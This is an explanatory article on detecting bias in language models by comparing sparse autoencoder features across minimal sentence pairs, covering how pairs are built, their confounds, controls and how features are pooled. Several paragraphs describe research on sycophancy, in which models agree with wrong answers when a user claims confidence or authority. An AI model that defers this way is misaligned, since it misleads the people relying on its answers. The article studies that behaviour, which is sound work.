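# Probing language models for bias with minimal sentence pairs: what differences in internal features show

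## What are minimal pairs and internal features?

A minimal pair is two texts that are the same except for one attribute under study. For example, "The nurse said he was tired" and "The nurse said she was tired" differ only in the gender of the pronoun. To look for bias in a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots, which writes by predicting one piece of text after another), researchers give it both sentences and compare what happens. In the simplest version, they compare only the model's answers. They might ask after each sentence whether the nurse should go home early, and count how often the model says yes.

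A newer version also compares the numbers that the model computes on its way to an answer. Comparing answers alone has two limits. First, it covers only the questions asked, and a model could treat the two nurses alike on every test question but differently on the next one. Second, a difference in answers can have more than one cause. The model might link women with fatigue, or it might have taken "she" to mean the nurse and "he" to mean a patient the nurse was talking about, since the sentence allows both readings. Seeing which internal quantities changed may help a researcher tell these explanations apart.

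### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that much later work has adopted. In this description, each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so at any depth the residual stream is the token's embedding plus everything the earlier layers added.

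The model alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token's vector into another's, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform each token's vector on its own. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score for every token that could come next. Each token's vector holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one.

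In a model that writes from left to right, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. The two sentences in the nurse pair therefore produce identical vectors at "The", "nurse" and "said". At the fourth word, the vectors differ before any layer has run, because "he" and "she" have different embeddings. Differences at "was" and "tired" are more informative. The input words match again there, so the model must have carried any difference forward from the pronoun through an attention layer.

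Knowing that two vectors differ is of little use unless we can tell how they differ. The individual numbers in the residual stream depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. The neurons inside the MLP layers look more promising, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their suggested explanation is superposition, in which a network with more things to represent than neurons gives each thing its own combination of neurons. This works tolerably well as long as few of those things occur at once.

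### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing that mixture. It is a small second network, which researchers train on vectors that they have collected from the model, and its task is to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Write h for the model's vector at one token. The encoder computes

a = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e)

and the decoder rebuilds the vector, up to a remainder:

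h = W_d a + b_d + error

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset b_d from its input and multiplies by a matrix W_e, which has one row for each dictionary entry. It then adds a second offset b_e and applies ReLU, which changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. The output, a, is a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each column of the decoder's matrix W_d is one direction in the dictionary, and each such direction is a feature. A feature's number in a is its activation, which measures how strongly the feature is present at that token. The decoder multiplies every column by the matching number in a, sums the products and adds b_d back.

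The list a is usually much longer than h. Bricken and colleagues took an MLP layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on it, using 8 billion data points. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an autoencoder with that much room could simply copy the original vector, using one feature for each coordinate and leaving the rest at zero. The reconstruction would be perfect, but we would learn nothing from the features.

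The sparsity constraint prevents this. In the original design, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, so a feature has to reduce the error by more than its activation adds to the penalty. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that a heavy penalty leaves few features active and loses information, while a light one reconstructs well but gives features that are harder to interpret. Some current SAEs enforce sparsity more directly. Those in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), for the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families of open models, either zero every activation below a learned threshold or keep only the k largest. That leaves hundreds of features active out of 10,000 to 100,000.

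The error is the part of h that the active features don't reproduce, and it can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest SAE had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's vectors, leaving up to 35 percent in the error.

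A line of algebra shows why this matters for a minimal pair. Subtract one sentence's decoder equation from the other's, and the offset cancels:

h_he − h_she = W_d(a_he − a_she) + (error_he − error_she)

Comparing features captures only the first term on the right. The second term is the part of the difference that the features miss, and it could be large or related to gender. Two sentences could activate the same features to the same degree and still have different vectors.

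Researchers also disagree about what features are. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether a model is in some deep sense made of features or whether features are a useful description after the fact. But they found features that recur across models, which inclines them to think features are more than one model's quirks. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states that SAEs often yield meaningful features and that the effectiveness of SAEs is still debated.

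### How features get their labels

Training doesn't label features, so researchers have to work out what each one responds to. Shu and colleagues divide the methods for doing this into input-based and output-based. Input-based methods run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages that activate the feature most. A person or, more usually, another language model then summarises what the passages share. Output-based methods compare the feature's direction with the model's output vocabulary and list the words that the feature makes more likely. The two kinds of method can describe the same feature differently. Shu and colleagues cite findings that output-based methods are more promising for controlling what a model writes.

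A label based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly may not fit its weaker activations. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score how well roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features matched the proposed description. Strong activations matched well and weak ones less so. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature seemed to activate weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and a transit infrastructure feature activated weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. They had more trouble measuring the opposite failure, where a text matches the label but the feature stays at zero.

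Suppose a feature labelled "women in caring jobs" (an invented example) activates weakly in the "she" sentence. The label is at best a guess about what the feature is doing there. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* takes an even more cautious approach. Because language models have no senses and do not use language as people do, the paper adopts a behaviourist account of what a feature "means" and bases its measurements on cause and effect.

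### Where paired testing comes from

The term "minimal pair" comes from linguistics. Phonologists use pairs such as "let" and "lit" to show that English treats the two vowels as different sounds, because swapping them gives a different word. Grammarians compare whole sentences in the same way, and in the 2010s researchers began testing language models with such pairs. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 generated pairs and tests whether a model gives the correct sentence in each pair, such as "The cats annoy Tim", a higher probability than the incorrect one, "The cats annoys Tim". The researchers kept length and vocabulary nearly constant within a pair, since both affect a sentence's probability regardless of its grammar.

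The other precursor of minimal pairs is the hiring audit. Early audits sent matched actors, one white and one from a minority, to apply for the same job. Critics objected that matching and training could not make two people alike in everything but race, and that the actors knew the study's purpose. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, used fictitious résumés instead of actors. They sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers, and randomly assigned each résumé a distinctively white or distinctively African American name. Résumés with white names got callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with African American names.

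Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names to résumés at random, so the names must have caused the gap in callbacks. It is harder to tell what the names conveyed to employers. A name suggests race without stating it, some employers may not notice the name, and it might also suggest social class. The researchers tested for an effect of class using data on mothers' education, and found little relationship between a name's social background and its callback rate.

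Language models allow closer pairing than any of this. An employer would probably notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so an audit has to use different résumés and compare average results. A model can process the same text twice, with one word changed, without the first run affecting the second.

Linguists use minimal pairs to check that a model makes a distinction it should make, while auditors use them to find distinctions that shouldn't be made. A model fails the linguist's test if it cannot tell "The cats annoy Tim" from its ungrammatical partner, whereas an audit is meant to detect employers who treat Emily and Lakisha differently. Both concerns apply to "he" and "she", because a model must distinguish them to get the grammar right, but for many other purposes the choice between them should make no difference.

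### From a difference in features to a charge of bias

Someone who has compared the features of a pair may want to make any of three claims:

1. The model's features differ between the two sentences.
2. That difference changes the model's answer.
3. The change in the answer is unfair or unwarranted.

The nurse pair is almost guaranteed to show a difference in features. If the sentence continues "The nurse said he was tired of repeating", the next word should be "himself", and in the partner sentence it should be "herself". Every word after the pronoun is the same in both, so the model can get this right only if information about the pronoun has reached the vector at "repeating". Models do get it right. On the part of BLiMP that tests whether words like "himself" agree with their antecedents in gender or number, Warstadt and colleagues found that GPT-2, a model from 2019, preferred the correct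 sentence 99.6 percent of the time, compared with 97.5 percent for individual human raters. (BLiMP relies on stereotyped pairings of names with genders, so even a grammar test makes some social assumptions.) The difference might still not appear in a particular SAE's features, because the SAE could leave the gender information in its error term.

Whether the difference changes an answer depends on the question. If a user asks for the fourth word from the end of the original sentence, the answer is "said" both times. If the user asks for a French translation, and the nurse is the one who is tired, the answer should change with gender, using "infirmier" in one case and "infirmière" in the other. If the user asks how competent the nurse seems on a scale of one to ten, a gap between the two scores would be hard to defend. The same gender features may well be active in all of these cases. Identifying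 them cannot settle whether the model treats anyone unfairly, because that requires a view, from outside the model, about what the answer should depend on. Bertrand and Mullainathan did not need to know how employers reached their decisions. They saw the employers' answers change, and their case that the change was unwarranted depended on the résumés being otherwise comparable.

These steps are still needed when a feature's label mentions bias. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to slurs and to subtler forms of bias, but warned against reading too much into their existence. They noted that knowing about lies is different from telling them. Similarly, a model that helps a moderator find slurs in a comment thread needs some internal means of recognising them.

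Researchers test whether a difference in features affects a model's answers by altering the features and observing the output. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes a method that scores separately how well a feature corresponds to a linguistic phenomenon and how well intervening on the feature controls it. A feature can score high on one measure and low on the other, and even a feature that affects the output may not represent what it seemed to. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for features that detect grammatical errors. They ran BLiMP pairs through six open models, from GPT-2 small to a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters, and ranked SAE features by how much more strongly they responded to the incorrect sentence. Then they set the top-ranked features to zero. If these features were error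 detectors, this should make the incorrect sentence more probable without changing the probability of the correct one.

For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, zeroing the top-ranked features raised the average log-probability of the incorrect sentences by 0.26 and that of the correct sentences by 0.23. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen features lowered both by about 0.02. The top-ranked features therefore affected the model's predictions, but by almost the same amount for correct and incorrect sentences, which suggests that they encode something about fluency in general. Only one of thirteen grammatical phenomena met all the study's criteria with statistical significance, and only in GPT-2. If the pairs had differed in gender, a researcher who ranked the features without testing their effects might have reported a list of gender-bias features. Hardy and Padó leave open why so few phenomena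 met the criteria. Their ranking may pick the wrong features, the SAEs may have merged the right ones with others, or the relevant features may be spread over several layers.

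## How are pairs built so that only one thing differs?

Hardy and Padó took their pairs from BLiMP, where a rule of grammar determines which word to swap and which version is correct. No such rule exists for gender, sentiment or authority, so researchers have to pick the words themselves, and most words change more than the intended attribute. A name that signals a Black woman may also be rare in the model's training text, and a sentence that claims expertise is usually longer than one that doesn't.

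### From an attribute to a set of pairs

Researchers start by choosing an attribute and a cue, meaning the words that convey it. To indicate that a user is Black, they could give a name, write the request in African American English or state the fact. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such cues are interchangeable. The researchers sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2) and measured how much each cue changed the answers compared with giving no cue. The effects of different name lists for the same group had a correlation of about 0.99, while the effects of dialect correlated with those of other cues at only about 0.49. On average, a Black cue and a White cue of the same type had more similar effects (0.98)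 than two types of cue for the same group (0.66). Researchers who vary only names therefore need more evidence before they can generalise their results to race.

The next step is to write templates, which are sentences with a slot for the cue. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) provides a good model in Winogender, a set of sentences for testing software that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Winogender has two templates for each of 60 occupations. In one paramedic sentence, the paramedic performs CPR on a passenger even though "she" knew it was too late, and in the other, even though "she" was already dead. The ending settles who "she" is, so the answer shouldn't change when "he" replaces "she". The nurse pair from the previous section lacks this safeguard. With three pronouns and two ways of referring to the second person, "the passenger"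 or "someone", this gives 60 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 720 sentences.

Every sentence then needs a check for grammar and plausibility. Rudinger and colleagues had ten online workers judge each one, and the majority agreed with the intended answer in 718 of the 720. Software can do some of the checking. Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) wrote a program for *WinoPron*, a repaired and enlarged version of Winogender, to confirm that paired templates were identical up to the pronoun and contained no other pronouns. A human reader is still needed to catch faults such as ambiguity. For instance, Gautam and colleagues found that a sentence about a doctor, a patient and "his diagnosis" is ambiguous, because "his" could refer to the doctor who makes the diagnosis or the patient who receives it.

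Pairs need to come from more than one template. If every pair begins with "The nurse said", the features that differ may relate to nurses or reported speech, and the result may not hold for sentences about a teacher writing a letter. A template's fixed text can also signal a group before the slot is filled. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites evidence from nine open models that the prose of résumés reveals demographic identity even after identifying details are removed.

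Finally, researchers should hold some pairs back. An SAE has thousands of features, so if someone ranks them by how much they differ across 50 pairs, a few will rank high by chance. Researchers can then check whether the same features differ in the held-back pairs. It's best to divide the pairs by template and by cue word, because a random division could put the same sentence in both halves, once with "Emily" and once with "Anne", and the second half would then confirm very little.

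### What else changes when one word changes

**Frequency.** Take "John ran into his old football friend" and "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend". Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, use this pair to show that a model might find the first sentence more probable just because "John" is the more common name. Their remedy is to leave the differing words out of the score. They hide one shared word at a time, ask the model to predict it from everything else, and add up the results:

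score(S) = Σ log P(uᵢ | the other shared words, M)

Here the uᵢ are the words both sentences share ("ran", "into", "old" and so on) and M is the set of words that differ. The rarity of "Shaniqua" no longer lowers the score directly, but Nangia and colleagues acknowledge that it can still affect the score indirectly, because a model may have only a vague representation of a name it has rarely encountered. This indirect effect is the main problem when comparing internal features, and no scoring formula removes it.

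**Number of tokens.** Rare names also tend to split into more tokens. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) looked at 5,748 first names from US voter files and found that White names and male names were the most likely to be a single token for BERT, a 2018 language model. They then gave BERT multiple-choice questions about social situations, using 686 names, and recorded which words in the wrong answers led the model to choose them for each name. These error patterns separated names of different races with the same number of tokens, almost perfectly in most comparisons. They also separated names with different numbers of tokens within one race and gender. The pattern was weaker in RoBERTa and GPT-2. A study that compares one-token White names with three-token Black names therefore cannot separate the effect of race from the effect of token count.

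Paired cues can also differ in how many tokens they contain. If one name is a single token and the other is two, every later word sits one position further along in the sentence with the two-token name, so vectors at the same position belong to different words. Researchers can align the sentences word by word, but choosing cues with equal token counts is safer. They have to check the counts for each model. "Nancy", for example, is one token for BERT but two for GPT-2.

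**Age, class and identity.** The name Ethel suggests a much older person than Madison does. Names also suggest social class, which was already a concern in Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiments. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five current models with job, loan and emergency-room applications that differed only in the applicant's name. They concede that their design cannot separate race from the class a name implies. A name may even identify a particular person. An and Rudinger point out that a model should give different birth years for Adam Smith and Bessie Smith.

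Changing one word can also change how plausible a sentence is. "She is pregnant" and "He is pregnant" differ by one word, but the second is so unusual that a model may treat it as a mistake, a joke or a statement about a trans man. A feature that responds to surprising text would then look like a gender feature. Milder cases are harder to deal with because the surprise can be part of the stereotype under study, as when a model may not expect a mechanic to be female. Researchers can't remove that surprise and keep the stereotype, but they can drop sentences that would be odd for unrelated reasons.

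### Good and faulty pairs

The faulty gender pair below is the one from Nangia and colleagues. They also quote the faulty sentiment pair, which comes from StereoSet, another stereotype benchmark. StereoSet's creators wrote that pair to contrast stereotypes, so it is faulty only when used to study sentiment.

| Attribute | Better pair | Faulty pair | What else differs in the faulty pair |
|---|---|---|---|
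| Gender | "The cashier told the customer that his shift ended soon" / "… her shift …" | "John ran into his old football friend" / "Shaniqua ran into her …" | The race the name suggests and how common the name is |
| Sentiment | "The breakfast was good" / "The breakfast was bad" | "My mother is very accomplished" / "… overbearing" | The trait: one word is about achievement, the other about manner |
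| Claimed authority | "A senior doctor said the answer is B" / "A junior doctor …" | "As a cardiologist with twenty years' experience, I'm certain it's B" / "I think it's B" | Length, confidence and medical vocabulary |

Even the better sentiment pair changes more than tone. Describing a breakfast as bad instead of good also changes the facts, so some difference in the model's answers is appropriate.

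Authority is the hardest of the three to isolate, because people who claim it tend to write more, sound surer and use the vocabulary of their field. Each of these differences needs its own comparison. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) places a one-sentence suggestion before multiple-choice questions and varies its parts separately. To change only confidence, it keeps the user as the speaker and replaces "I think the answer might be B" with "I'm quite sure the answer is B". To change credibility, it keeps the same stranger as the speaker and adds that the stranger "gets these things wrong almost every time". That clause makes the sentence eight words longer, so length could account for some of the effect. Replacing "wrong" with "right" would give a comparison sentence of the same length. To control for topic words, one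 could compare "a cardiologist" with "a heart patient", since both bring in medicine but only the cardiologist has the credentials.

Yao and colleagues also include the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which mentions an answer without endorsing it. A model may lean towards B merely because the letter has appeared, so they compare the effect of every other suggestion with this baseline.

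*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) likewise separates expertise ("I am an expert in this area") from confidence ("I am very sure that the answer is X"), which are easy to vary together by accident. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) keeps the question and suggested answer constant while comparing a neutral suggestion, an assertive one ("I think the answer is this new option") and an authoritative one attributed to an attending physician or senior economist. The authoritative version adds a title but also moves the opinion from the user to a third person, so comparing it with the assertive version alone doesn't isolate the effect of authority.

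Papers also disagree about what counts as authority. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) presented users as beginners, intermediates or advanced, and each model's rate of agreement with wrong opinions varied by no more than 4.4 percent across these levels. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) objects that these labels describe skill, while authority comes from institutions. It also suggests that models may discount what users claim about themselves. It uses medical questions and attributes opinions in the third person to people such as a board-certified physician. The two designs therefore vary different things, although both are described as varying "authority".

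### What earlier benchmarks got wrong

Much of the practical knowledge about faulty pairs comes from benchmarks published between 2018 and 2020 for systems that are now obsolete. One of these benchmarks, WinoBias, came out in the same month as Winogender. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a set of 3,160 sentences written from 40 occupations. Each sentence mentions two occupations, such as a physician and a secretary, and appears in two versions, one with a male pronoun and one with a female pronoun.

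Six years later, Gautam and colleagues found faults in Winogender that its validation had missed. Of the 120 templates, 89 used the subject form ("he", "she"), 27 the possessive ("his", "her") and only 4 the object form ("him", "her"), yet users of the benchmark treated all the forms as equivalent. Some paired templates were not parallel, and 17 percent needed changes to work with "they", because "he was" becomes "they were". The word "her" can also cause mistakes, because it corresponds to both "him" and "his". On the repaired and balanced set, the scores of nine systems fell by 10 points on average. Part of that drop presumably comes from the added object forms, which were harder for the systems.

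CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs on nine kinds of bias, from race to physical appearance. Paid online workers wrote a sentence about a disadvantaged group and then edited it to be about an advantaged one. Nangia and colleagues collected 2,000 pairs, had five more workers judge each one, and removed 490 based on the votes and two more for technical reasons. A pair needed only three votes out of six, and the writer's own vote counted, so the votes of two other workers were enough. Even the examples in the paper have faults. One pair turns "People from the Middle East" into "People from the Canada", and another replaces "Mentally ill people" with "White people", which contrasts a disability with a race.

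In 2021, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues audited several of these benchmarks. Besides bad grammar, they found that many CrowS-Pairs items don't make clear which stereotype they test or how the two sentences would reveal it. Researchers continued to use the set. *What's Not Said Still Hurts* (2025) reports CrowS-Pairs scores alongside its own and cites the audit as a reason to treat high CrowS-Pairs scores with caution.

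Recent audits have found similar problems in newer material. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) used a small GPT-2 model to score RedditBias, a collection of Reddit comments about social groups. Average perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model) differed by about 24,000 between comments containing "bride" and comments containing "jew". A normal difference for neutral vocabulary would have been about 1,200. Any test that relies on sentence probability would count this gap as bias.

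*Qistas* (2026), a preregistered fairness protocol, includes an audit of its own test items, which found faults that a quick look at a spreadsheet would miss. In four of 24 groups, the two "alternative phrasings" of a question were identical. In five, the dialect version was a bracketed placeholder that still counted as coverage. A variable called "gender" contained tribal affiliations. The developers could fully correct ten of the groups by editing or redesigning them, while eleven needed new writing.

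Two benchmarks with sound items may still measure different things. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests, including WinoBias, on ten recent models. Eight detected gender bias. The other two, BBQ and BiasAsker, had little left to detect because models now almost always answer them neutrally. The eight tests' rankings of models by bias matched no better than chance would predict, although with nine models in that comparison, only strong agreement could have been detected. The direction of the bias also differed between tests. Models tended to favour women when choosing between equal job candidates but followed male stereotypes in WinoBias sentences.

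### Controls, and what each one rules out

A placebo pair changes the wording but not the attribute, for instance by replacing one White woman's name with another. It tests whether any substitution would have had the same effect. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) inserted "White", "Black" or the irrelevant word "standing" into the same inputs and measured the change in F1, an accuracy score between 0 and 1, for five models. F1 changed by 0.102 with "Black", 0.025 with "White" and −0.008 with "standing", so merely inserting a word is unlikely to explain the larger changes. A placebo should match the real cue as closely as possible in frequency and token count, and "standing" is only a rough match for a racial label. Names from the same racial group are closer matches, and *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found that swapping them produced a much smaller internal difference than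 swapping names from different groups.

Placebos can also expose a faulty measurement. Vohra and Ravikiran disguised some of their fairness tests as rankings of applicants of varying quality, then asked the models in a multiple-choice question what each request was for. The models called 70 percent of the disguised requests fairness tests, but they also gave that answer for 74 percent of placebo requests, which involved no contrast in race or gender. They did so because the multiple-choice question had suggested the answer. When they had to answer in their own words, they called 2 percent of the disguised requests fairness tests.

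Paraphrase pairs keep the contrast and reword the rest, which guards against a result that depends on one phrasing. Yao and colleagues wrote two versions of each suggestion for this reason. The rewording must be the same in both members of a pair. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions for a subset of job applications, the comparison between Black and White names seemed to reverse, with a gap of −0.32. They then noticed that the two groups of names were on different applications, and that the gap was −0.01 on the applications both groups shared.

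Swapping in both directions means writing half the original sentences about each group. In CrowS-Pairs, workers always wrote the sentence about the disadvantaged group first, then edited it to make its partner. Edited copies can be clumsy, so a model might prefer the original simply because it reads better. The published scores allow a rough check, because the original expresses a stereotype in 1,290 pairs and contradicts one in the other 218. If only natural wording mattered, models would prefer the more stereotyped sentence more than half the time in the first set and less than half the time in the second. RoBERTa preferred it in 66.3 percent of the first set and 51.4 percent of the second, BERT in 61.1 and 56.9 percent, and ALBERT, a third model of that period, in 67.7 and 63.3 percent. All three rates are lower in the second set but still above half, so editing may explain some of the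 apparent bias, especially RoBERTa's, but not all of it.

The same precaution applies to the order in which applicants are listed. Vohra and Ravikiran found that applicants listed first gained 0.11 places in a ranking of four, an effect at least as large as any effect of race they measured. If one group were always listed first, the effect of position would look like favouritism towards that group.

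The last control crosses a second attribute with the first. WinoBias crosses the gender of the pronoun with the stereotype of the occupation. Write s(he, physician) for a system's accuracy when "he" refers to the physician, and likewise for the other three combinations. The measure of bias is then:

½[s(he, physician) + s(she, secretary)] − ½[s(she, physician) + s(he, secretary)]

If a system is worse at "she" in general, one term in each bracket falls by the same amount, so the difference between the brackets doesn't change. Being worse at sentences about secretaries also cancels out, which leaves only a link between a gender and a job. In tests of authority, crossing a professor and a stranger with "said" and "insisted" shows whether a title has the same effect at both levels of confidence. The Equity Evaluation Corpus combines names with emotion words in a similar way.

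These controls guard against seeing bias that isn't there. A study that finds no bias also needs to check that its method could have detected one, by planting a difference of known size and seeing whether the method recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their emergency-room rankings. They recovered 0.48 when they planted a difference of 0.50. They recovered 0.08 when they planted 0.10, but the margin of error included zero, so their method could have missed a bias that small.

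## How are the features of two sentences compared?

Once the pairs are ready, comparing their features takes six steps:

1. Run both sentences through the model and save every token's residual stream vector at one layer.
2. Line up the tokens of the two sentences and decide which ones to read.
3. Encode each of those vectors separately, using an SAE made for that layer. Every token now has an activation for every feature.
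4. When reading more than one token, pool the activations into a single number per feature, usually their average or their maximum.
5. Score the features. A score can be a feature's activation in one sentence, the difference between the two sentences, or its selectivity, meaning how much more often it activates on one kind of text than on others.
6. Compare the scores within one pair or across all the pairs.

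Each layer normally has its own SAE with its own set of features, so feature 500 at layer 6 is unrelated to feature 500 at layer 8. The two sentences therefore have to be compared using the same SAE. Researchers choose the layer partly for convenience. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) used layer 8 of GPT-2 small's 12 layers because they expected the model to have represented the possible answers by then, and because the features at that layer have well-documented labels.

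### Which tokens to read

In the nurse pair, the features that differ most at the pronoun will probably be those for "he" and "she", regardless of how the model uses them later. Comparing features at the later words that both sentences share is more informative, but the result depends on which word is chosen.

Measuring features only at a sentence's adjectives can miss sentiment that the model stores at other words or at punctuation. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 small a set of short film reviews that ended "Conclusion: This movie is". The model copied the sentiment of the earlier adjective and verb onto the neutral word "movie" at the end, then used all three words to predict the next one. In real reviews, commas also carried sentiment. When the researchers removed the sentiment direction only at commas,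 the model they tested lost 36 percent of its above-chance accuracy at classifying the reviews.

Features are often compared at the last token because it can draw on the whole text. But the vector there is also used to predict the next word. At the end of "The nurse said she was tired", the model may be predicting a full stop, and the vector may carry little information about gender, even though later tokens could still retrieve it from earlier ones.

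An average over the whole sentence includes the words before the pronoun, whose vectors are identical in both sentences and make the pair look more alike, and the pronoun itself, which makes the pair look less alike. Averaging over only "was" and "tired" avoids both effects. As *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains, averaging also dilutes a signal that appears at only a few tokens. Taking the maximum preserves such a signal but is more sensitive to outliers.

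Studies that compare these options differ on which is best. In that paper, the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, and the maximum worked best for social and governance content. *Follow the Features* (2026) used features to select training data and found a small advantage for the last token over the average. *Latent Terms* (2026), which built a search index from features, did slightly better with sums than with maxima. All of these tasks had a measure of success that could show which option worked best, but a bias study usually has none, so it should report whether its result holds for a different choice of token.

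### Padding and averaging errors

*Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, an early draft of a hobbyist's study of GPT-2 small, describes two mistakes that are easy to make when pooling. The author ran 70 short texts in seven categories, such as Python code and casual conversation, through the model to find "specialist" features, which exceeded an activation of 5 on more texts inside a category than outside it. The author initially found almost none.

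The first mistake was to include padding when averaging each feature's activations over a text. Programs that process several texts at once add filler tokens to the shorter ones to make all the lengths equal. Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 at one token of a four-token text and zero at the others. Its average is 2. If the program pads the text to 16 tokens and the feature stays at zero on the filler, the average drops to 0.5. In a minimal pair, padding is most misleading when one sentence is a token longer than the other. The shorter sentence then gets more filler, and a feature that responds to filler could be mistaken for one that responds to gender.

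The second mistake was to average the model's vectors before encoding them. For example, a feature's value just before ReLU might be 6 at one token and −6 at another.

Encode, then average: [ReLU(6) + ReLU(−6)] / 2 = (6 + 0) / 2 = 3

Average, then encode: ReLU([6 + (−6)] / 2) = ReLU(0) = 0

Averaging activations across tokens before encoding them can make a feature disappear even when it is strongly active at one token. With a plain ReLU, averaging first can lower a feature's value but never raise it. In an SAE that zeroes everything below a learned threshold, averaging first can lower or raise the value. For example, if the threshold is 3 and the feature's values before thresholding are 5 and 2 at two tokens, encoding first gives (5 + 0) / 2 = 2.5, while averaging first gives 3.5.

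After correcting both mistakes, the author found specialists for all seven categories at each of the four layers tested. This is weak evidence for the corrections, because the best feature in four categories scored only 1 or 2 out of 10, and the author chose and scored features on the same texts. The arithmetic is a better reason to encode first.

Averaging before encoding is correct, however, for an SAE trained on the average vectors of whole passages, as in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026). Order also matters when researchers shorten the feature list before pooling. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) keeps only the N most active features at each token and then adds them up across tokens, so a feature that is moderately active throughout a sentence but never in the top N gets a total of zero.

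### What each measure ignores

Suppose an SAE has six features, with activations of 9, 6, 3, 2.1, 2.0 and 0 in one sentence and 9, 6, 3, 1.9, 2.0 and 1.0 in its partner. The top four features are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the first sentence and 1, 2, 3 and 5 in the second, so the shared count is 3. Jaccard similarity divides this count by the number of distinct features across both lists. Two lists of k features with o in common contain 2k − o distinct features, so J = o/(2k − o), which here is 3/5 = 0.6. For a fixed k, J contains the same information as the shared count but on a different scale. For example, lists that share half their features have a J of only one third.

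Cosine similarity, which uses all six activations, is 0.996, so the sentences are almost identical by this measure. The lists differ only because features 4 and 5 are nearly tied. Feature 6, the only one that switched on, is on neither list. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* uses Jaccard similarity to sort documents into groups, where a few near-ties matter less than in a single pair.

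In the table below, a and b are a feature's activations in the two sentences of a pair. The first three measures compare two sentences, while the last three summarize one feature across many pairs.

| Measure | Definition | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Shared count | o = the number of features on both top-k lists | Order and strength within the lists, and every feature outside them |
| Jaccard similarity | o / (2k − o) | The same as the shared count |
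| Cosine similarity | Σab / (√Σa² · √Σb²), summed over features | Overall strength, and which features differ |
| Mean paired difference | The average of a − b over all pairs | How much the difference varies between pairs |
| Cohen's d | (mean of a − mean of b) / pooled standard deviation | Which sentences belong together, and the size of the difference in activation units |
| Share moving the same way | Pairs that move in the more common direction / pairs in which the feature changes | How far the feature moves |

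The mean paired difference favours features that have large activations to begin with, and a single odd pair can produce a high value. Cohen's d corrects for scale by dividing by the pooled standard deviation:

s = √{[(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)}

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of texts in the two groups, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the feature's activation within each group. The correction can give very different features similar values of d. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared sentences that GPT-2 small had completed wrongly with ones it had completed correctly. One feature averaged 10.3 on the failures and 0.18 on the successes, while another averaged 0.48 and 0.007. The first difference is about 21 times as large as the second, but the values of d were 2.93 and 2.66.

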